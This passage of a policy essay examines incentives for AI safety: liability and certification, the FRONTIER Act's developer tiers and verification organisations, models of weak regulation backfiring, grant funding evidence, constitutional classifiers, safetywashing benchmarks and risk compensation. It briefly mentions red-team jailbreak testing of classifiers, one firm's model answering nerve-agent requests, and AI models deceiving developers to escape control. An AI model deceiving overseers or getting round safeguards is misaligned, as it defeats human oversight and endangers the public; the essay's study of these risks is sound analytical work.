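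An AI developer could do something similar by selling the government a carefully monitored version of its model and running the same model with fewer safeguards elsewhere. It could also decline the contracts. Without liability, a developer in the earlier example would lose $10 million by paying for the whole safety project alone, so it would accept contracts requiring the project only if they brought in more than $10 million in profit. The developers most worth influencing may be those that care least about government work. A company that already meets the standard would be rewarded without doing any more for safety.

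The conditions also depend on what the government wants. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Trump administration wanted fewer limits on how it could use the company's models.

Some states have considered giving certified AI companies legal privileges instead. Weil describes a Connecticut pilot that lets the state approve up to five private bodies to certify AI companies. A certificate would help a company in court but not protect it completely. A failed California bill, SB 813, would have shielded certified developers from liability. Weil objects that such a shield gives developers a reason to do only what earns the certificate, rather than a reason to reduce risk by any worthwhile means.

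### How a weak rule can lower safety

A minimum standard can reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that produces a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The government first announces the minimum level of safety, if there is one. The producer then invests in the model's safety and performance. The specialist adds to both and sells the product, and the two companies share the revenue.

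In the main example, they share it equally. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product brings in $1 million, and a company that adds *x* units of safety pays *x*² million dollars. Without a rule, each company adds safety until another unit would cost as much as its half of the revenue:

2*x* = 0.5, so *x* = 0.25.

The product therefore ends up with a safety level of 0.5. Now suppose the government requires the specialist to sell a product with a level of at least 0.4. The product already exceeds that minimum, but the producer can now add no safety, knowing that the specialist will have to reach 0.4 alone. The safety level then falls to 0.4. The producer's revenue from safety drops from $250,000 to $200,000, but it saves the $62,500 it would have spent, so it gains $12,500.

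The producer couldn't do this without the rule, because the specialist would still have added only 0.25 and the producer would have lost more revenue than it saved. The figures in the table are calculated from the model's formulas.

| Minimum safety level | Producer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
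| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 for the specialist | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 for the producer and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In this example, the rule backfires when the minimum lies between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range, the producer earns more by continuing to invest. Above it, the specialist does all the safety work but the product is safer than before. In the last row, both companies also earn more than without a rule. Each wanted the other to do more but could not trust a promise to do so, and the law makes that promise binding.

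Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule on the specialist backfires whenever costs follow this general pattern and both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without a rule. Letting the companies renegotiate their revenue shares after they learn of the rule doesn't prevent this. A rule that applies only to the producer doesn't backfire.

Tsoy finds no such effect, and attributes the difference to how Laufer and colleagues model costs, competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, a business adds to the developer's safety training until it reaches the total it wants. If that total is 0.5, a legal minimum of 0.4 changes nothing, because the business would make up for any cut by the developer with or without the law. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist makes up for a cut only when the law forces it to. Tsoy's developer also negotiates its fee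 after training the model, so it earns less if it leaves more of the safety training to the business.

Which model fits better probably depends on the risk. A travel agency can train a chatbot to stop giving bad legal advice, so it may well make up for what the developer leaves out. It can't do much about an AI that deceives its own developer. There is good reason to place the duty on the developer of the general-purpose AI, because a safety minimum for that developer never lowers safety in either model, although Tsoy warns that a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market.

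### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill on frontier AI, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would place its duties on developers. It would sort them into three tiers by the computing power they use to train a model and, for the upper two tiers, also by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. Each tier would add to the duties of the one below.

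| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ computing operations for one model | Publish a report with each new model, and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and register |
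| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation |

The auditor checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, while the verification organisation judges whether the framework and the developer's other safeguards are good enough. The verification organisation would report to the developer and the government at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to say what it will do about them, and the organisation would then give its opinion of the response.

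Breaking these rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day for each violation. A year-long violation could cost up to $365 million, about half a per cent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks and write the licensing rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes this office in a single line of its definitions.

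Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It makes one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The draft would have given developers 15 days to report most incidents, according to FPF. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees on 23 July and that it was still pending in September. That month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill cleared by a committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

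### Would developers do research or paperwork?

Much of what the FRONTIER Act requires is documentation. Developers must explain in their frameworks how they use widely accepted precautions. The annual audit could even reward developers for promising less, because a modest framework is easier to follow. The government's minimum requirements would limit this.

The verification organisations could increase demand for research. To get a licence, an organisation would have to explain how its tests will keep up with new models, and it would lose the licence if technology made its methods obsolete. This would give it a reason to pay for better tests, which it could use on several developers. A developer whose safeguards failed those tests would have a reason to look for better safeguards.

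But the FRONTIER Act sets a flexible standard, under which safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to produce $200 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. If a $12 million research project could halve the risk, it would cut the expected loss by $50 billion, yet the standard wouldn't require it. Rejecting a verification organisation's recommendations also isn't on the bill's list of violations, though later regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

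The duty to report incidents could help the government learn about near misses that companies might otherwise hide, because it covers a model's use of deception to escape its developer's control even if no harm follows. But it could also discourage monitoring. The 72-hour reporting period begins only when the developer has learned enough to believe that an incident has happened, so a developer that monitors its models less will find less to report. The verification organisation's access to staff and systems should make weak monitoring harder to hide.

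A developer's rivals would learn only some of what the government learns. Developers would publish their audit and verification reports, but they could remove trade secrets and details of their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which may be what another developer needs. The government's annual reports to Congress and the President under the bill would include only combined, anonymous information about incidents. Readers might learn from these reports that several developers have the same problem, but not how to fix it.

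### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

Each very large developer would choose and pay its own verification organisation. Weil compares this with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities could shop around for a favourable rating, which gave the agencies a reason to be lenient. The problem could be worse in AI, because so few companies are large enough to need a verification organisation. An organisation with five clients would lose a fifth of its business if one left because it was strict.

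Supporters of private verification often point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil replies that when the laboratory began in 1894, it had backing from fire insurers, who lost money if it approved something dangerous. Today's manufacturers want honest tests because their customers would suffer from a faulty product, but much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on people who never bought it.

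The bill has several safeguards against lenient assessors. An annual auditor's pay couldn't depend on its findings. Verification organisations would have to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the AI industry, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether they were. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected. But victims of a disaster could sue the organisation only over death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused the harm. Weil, who would rather have insurers do the assessing, also doubts that a government without much AI expertise could oversee the verification organisations well.

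A simpler remedy has worked for pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In a two-year experiment, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned some factories an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and a second team repeated some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The randomly assigned auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

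A judgment about catastrophic risk would be harder for a second team to check than a reading from a chimney. But assigning assessors at random and paying them centrally don't depend on such checks. The FRONTIER Act already has the government collect registration fees from large developers, so Congress could also have the government collect the assessors' fees and decide which organisation assesses which company.

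## Does more spending on safety research make AI systems safer?

More spending makes AI safer only if it pays for research that would not otherwise happen, the research produces a usable method, developers adopt the method, and the method prevents harm. There is good evidence that some safety methods work in tests and that developers use them. It is much less clear how much additional research results from extra spending, or how much harm the methods prevent.

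How much safety research spending helps depends most on the weakest step between funding the research and using its results. Suppose a fund pays for 100 projects and 40 produce equally useful methods, but developers adopt only 4 of them. Persuading developers to adopt another 4 would do as much good as doubling the budget.

### Does money produce research?

The only randomised evidence comes from medicine. In 2013 New Zealand's Health Research Council began drawing lots among grant applications that reviewers had shortlisted. HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, reports on a study that followed 88 applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 5 per cent fewer papers than losers and received 6 per cent more citations. But the true effect on publications could plausibly have been anything from a 33 per cent fall to a 39 per cent rise, so the trial was too small to show whether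 funding changed how much researchers published.

*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compares applicants who won British grants with those who did not, adjusting for differences between them. The winners did not publish more or attract more citations, but they raised much more research money afterwards. University researchers who lose one competition may do the work with other money. A two-person safety group might have to close without a grant, so funding it could add more research.

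In AI safety, the amount of funding an area receives often doesn't match the amount of research it produces. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, interpretability gets about 37 times the scientific attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, while funding for governance research outpaced publications. One likely reason is that AI companies pay for much interpretability research themselves, so that spending isn't counted as grants.

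### One method, from first paper to wider use

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are one of the best-documented examples of a safety method reaching products. They are separate models that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic wrote rules about what to allow, such as help with chemistry homework but not with chemical weapons, and used these rules to generate training examples.

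The first paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*, appeared in January 2025. In tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. But they increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent and made the model refuse another 0.38 per cent of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) says these drawbacks made the first system hard to deploy.

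The second version adds about 1 per cent to computing costs. A probe monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on computing for customers, the extra cost would fall from $237 million with the first version to about $10 million. The probe came out of interpretability research, the kind of exploratory work that developers have least reason to fund.

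Anthropic reports that the new system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests in a month of real use. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours making 198,000 attempts to defeat it and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic had earlier found two broad kinds of attack that got past the first version, and it expects attackers to keep inventing new ones.

Other developers adopted similar safeguards within months of the first paper. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes how, between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began saying that their best models might help someone make biological weapons. All four said they relied on classifiers or filters to prevent this. Anthropic and OpenAI published decent evidence that their safeguards worked, but Google DeepMind published almost none. xAI didn't explain what its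 filters were, and its model answered direct requests about making a nerve agent.

These rivals could have learned from Anthropic's research, but they might have built filters anyway. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025) listed monitoring of inputs and outputs among the general safeguards in developers' safety frameworks. The clearest case of someone reusing Anthropic's research comes from outside the largest companies. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is a constitutional classifier that anyone can download. It reports which rule a request seems to break, so a business can block some requests and send others to a person.

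Organizations can also adopt safety research without disclosing it. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* notes that many leading laboratories and government institutes already privately use tools from the research group Transluce, but laboratories rarely name such tools in public. A funder that counted only public mentions would therefore underestimate what its grants had achieved.

Nobody has measured how much harm the classifiers prevent. Someone who wants help with a weapon can turn to a less protected model, or to a stolen copy with the safeguards removed. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concludes that technical safeguards can reduce specific vulnerabilities, but their overall effect on harm remains uncertain. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) called constitutional classifiers and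 other companies' efforts "entirely inadequate" for preventing an existential disaster. The classifiers were built for the much easier task of blocking dangerous requests.

### Why safety scores mislead

Without data on harm, developers and funders often rely on benchmarks, standard tests that give each model a score. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general capability.

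They combined 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medical knowledge, into one capability score for each model. This score captured 70.8 per cent of the variation among 26 chat models. They then checked whether the models ranked in the same order on each safety benchmark as on the capability score. In the table, 100 per cent means exactly the same order, and a negative figure means more capable models tended to be less safe.

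| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
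| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so the first three safety benchmarks in the table could be mistaken for capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

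The formula used to measure an aspect of safety can matter as much as which aspect is measured. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when its stated confidence is 70 per cent. On one set of questions, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1 per cent.

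A model that repeats fewer falsehoods because it is more capable is still safer in that respect. Ren and colleagues reply that such problems will probably shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should work on problems that won't. This is also a good rule for funders who want their money to produce safety gains that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

Newer studies support part of this result and identify other problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected scores for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models differently. Scores on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to one another, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The results held for models released both before and after October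 2024.

Safety benchmarks can rank models differently without being bad benchmarks, because safety has several parts. For example, Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. But the scoring method affected the rankings more than what the benchmark tested, which is harder to justify.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of AI agents. In one test, a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. Another test measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a weak model can do well by trying to cause harm and failing.

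These faults matter for any incentive tied to a score. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and recommend, among other things, better estimates of probability. A funder could also pay only for improvement beyond what would be expected from a model's capability, although a developer could still train its model specifically for the benchmark.

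### Safety work that makes models more useful

Safety research can also make models more capable, an effect called a capability spillover. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems do what people want, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which became a popular product.

On the favourable reading, this is how safety research should work. Developers adopted the method because customers wanted it, without a subsidy or a law, and their models became less likely to give harmful answers. The method may also help with later safety work. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialists' feedback, expresses the hope that better feedback methods will improve AI systems at tasks whose goals are hard to specify, including alignment research.

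The unfavourable reading is that the method made language models profitable, which attracted money and sped up the race. *The Expertise Problem* accepts this possibility, warning that further progress could bring dangerous AI sooner and let more people train it for harmful purposes. Ren and colleagues' results give this reading some support, since more capable models scored higher on giving answers that people prefer.

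The right reading depends on what would have happened without the method. If developers would soon have found another way to make chatbots useful, the method made chatbots safer with little downside. But if it brought the AI boom forward by several years, the lost preparation time could outweigh that benefit. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but the favourable reading seems stronger for everyday harms than for catastrophic ones, because everyday harms are the ones customers notice.

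*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that safety researchers report how their work affects both safety and capability, and try to avoid general gains in capability. If a model scores 60 on a safety test, a method that raises the score to 70 and leaves capability unchanged is a clearer gain than one that also raises capability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes a different view. Requiring an AI agent to explain its reasoning in a form people can read may slow it down, and developers may then prefer an agent that doesn't explain itself. Making the safer agent faster is a gain in capability, but it could also lead developers to use that agent.

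### When a safeguard leads to a riskier release

People sometimes respond to a safeguard by taking more risk, which is called risk compensation. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which introduced a way of reading and steering a model's internal states, says that the method's success might make people worry less about deceptive AI and so encourage developers or countries to race harder.

The four companies' releases in 2025 fit this pattern. Until May of that year, AI companies had said that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. They then released models that might have such capabilities and argued that safeguards made this acceptable. They might have released these models even without the safeguards, in which case the safeguards only reduced the risk.

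Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to pause the general release of new frontier models is a clearer case of a release depending on safeguards. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up. Better safeguards would therefore bring the next release forward. Amodei wants a similar rule for the whole industry that would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

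Suppose a developer lets selected customers use an AI agent for 10 million tasks a year. One task in a million causes an accident, which costs $5 million on average. A new safeguard cuts the accident rate to one in five million tasks, so the developer opens the agent to everyone and use grows tenfold.

| Situation | Tasks per year | Accidents per year | Cost of each accident | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
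| No safeguard | 10 million | 10 | $5 million | $50 million |
| Safeguard, same use | 10 million | 2 | $5 million | $10 million |
| Safeguard, wider use | 100 million | 20 | $5 million | $100 million |
| Safeguard, wider use and a more powerful agent | 100 million | 20 | $15 million | $300 million |

Total harm doubles in the third row even though each task is much safer. Total harm would have fallen if use had grown less than fivefold. The wider release may still be worthwhile. If each task is worth $6 to the customer, the total value rises from $60 million to $600 million, and that increase is far larger than the extra harm. But the people harmed may not be the customers, and a catastrophe could outweigh years of these benefits.

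Risk compensation can also affect a whole society. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that visible failures lead governments and companies to spend more on safety. If a charity pays to prevent those failures, it may only replace work that they would have prompted. The argument applies less to research that doesn't affect these warning signs, such as ambitious attempts to solve alignment or methods for verifying treaties. Even where the argument holds, people may be hurt by failures that the charity could have prevented.

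### What extra money can't buy quickly

Safety research needs people, computing power and ideas, and a shortage of any of them limits what extra money can do.

The shortage of people is partly the companies' choice. In late 2026 Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects that include alignment (Rojas, 2026, in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). These employees already knew how frontier models work, so the company didn't have to wait years for universities to train new people. An outside funder can't reassign a developer's staff, but it can start new groups. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts a record 24 new safety organisations in 2024, many with one to five people.

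Money can pay for attempts to find good ideas, but nobody can know in advance how many will succeed. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, for example, announces that FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, aims for three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute doubt two of the field's main approaches, interpretability and monitoring a model's written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". Researchers could catch a model deceiving them and still not know how to train one that won't deceive them. If the reviewers are right, spending ten times as much on detection would help less than finding one good idea for prevention, which might need only a small grant.

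AI systems that do research could ease the shortage of safety researchers, since a funder could buy computing power instead of hiring people. But they also speed up capability research. Suppose a safety team would make 10 advances in the two years before its company's models became dangerous. If AI doubled the speed of all research, the models would become dangerous after one year, and the team would still have made 10 advances. Governments would also have half as long to respond.

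In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later stage of development less dangerous. Extra money therefore reduces the risk if it speeds up only safety research. Slowing capability research while safety research continues gives developers more safety knowledge by the time they reach each stage, but it also exposes them to that stage's dangers for longer. The delay reduces the risk only if the added knowledge outweighs the longer exposure.

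The time it takes people to check research could become the next limit on what more spending achieves. If AI agents write 1,000 safety papers a year and people can properly check only 50, paying for another 1,000 won't add much. Checking would be hardest if the AI that wrote a paper might be deceptive.

### How to measure what an incentive adds

A lottery among near-equal applicants is the most convincing way to find out what a grant adds, because only chance separates the winners from the losers. Funders already use such lotteries. The British Academy has drawn lots among applications above a quality threshold since 2022, and independent academics are analysing the results (*Partial randomisation trial extended small research grants*).

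Such a trial can be very slow if it measures the final benefit. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2024), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, work through a plan to test whether choosing British medical projects by lottery instead of committee would help patients more. The trial would need 1,320 applications to get 264 funded projects. Awarding the grants would take one large funder more than seven years, and the final results would arrive about 17 years after the start.

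A trial that asked only whether safety grants lead to more research could be much quicker. It might work like this:

1. Reviewers fund the best applications, reject the worst and draw lots among the rest.
2. Before the draw, the funder publishes the outcomes it will measure.
3. Two years later, it checks which projects the winners and losers completed.
4. Experts who don't know who won test any new methods.
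5. Developers report in confidence which methods they use.

If 70 per cent of the winners completed their projects and 40 per cent of the losers did, a trial with 53 applicants in each group would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The Alignment Project made 60 grants in its first round, so a fund of that size could run the trial if it had enough good applications. Adoption is harder to study because it is rare. If developers adopted 5 per cent of the winners' methods and 2 per cent of the losers', the trial would need almost 800 applicants in each group.

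The grants will also seem less valuable than they are if applicants who win them publish a useful method and those who don't build on it, because the two groups will look more alike. The funder could avoid much of this bias by choosing research topics, rather than applicants, by lottery and comparing progress on the funded and unfunded topics.

Tax credits are harder to test, because there are too few frontier developers to divide into groups. A government could ask each developer for a list of projects it would do only with a subsidy, then subsidise a random half of the projects. If many of the unsubsidised projects went ahead anyway, the subsidy was adding little. A developer could cancel those projects to make the subsidy look effective, so the government would also need to check whether the developer's total safety research had grown.
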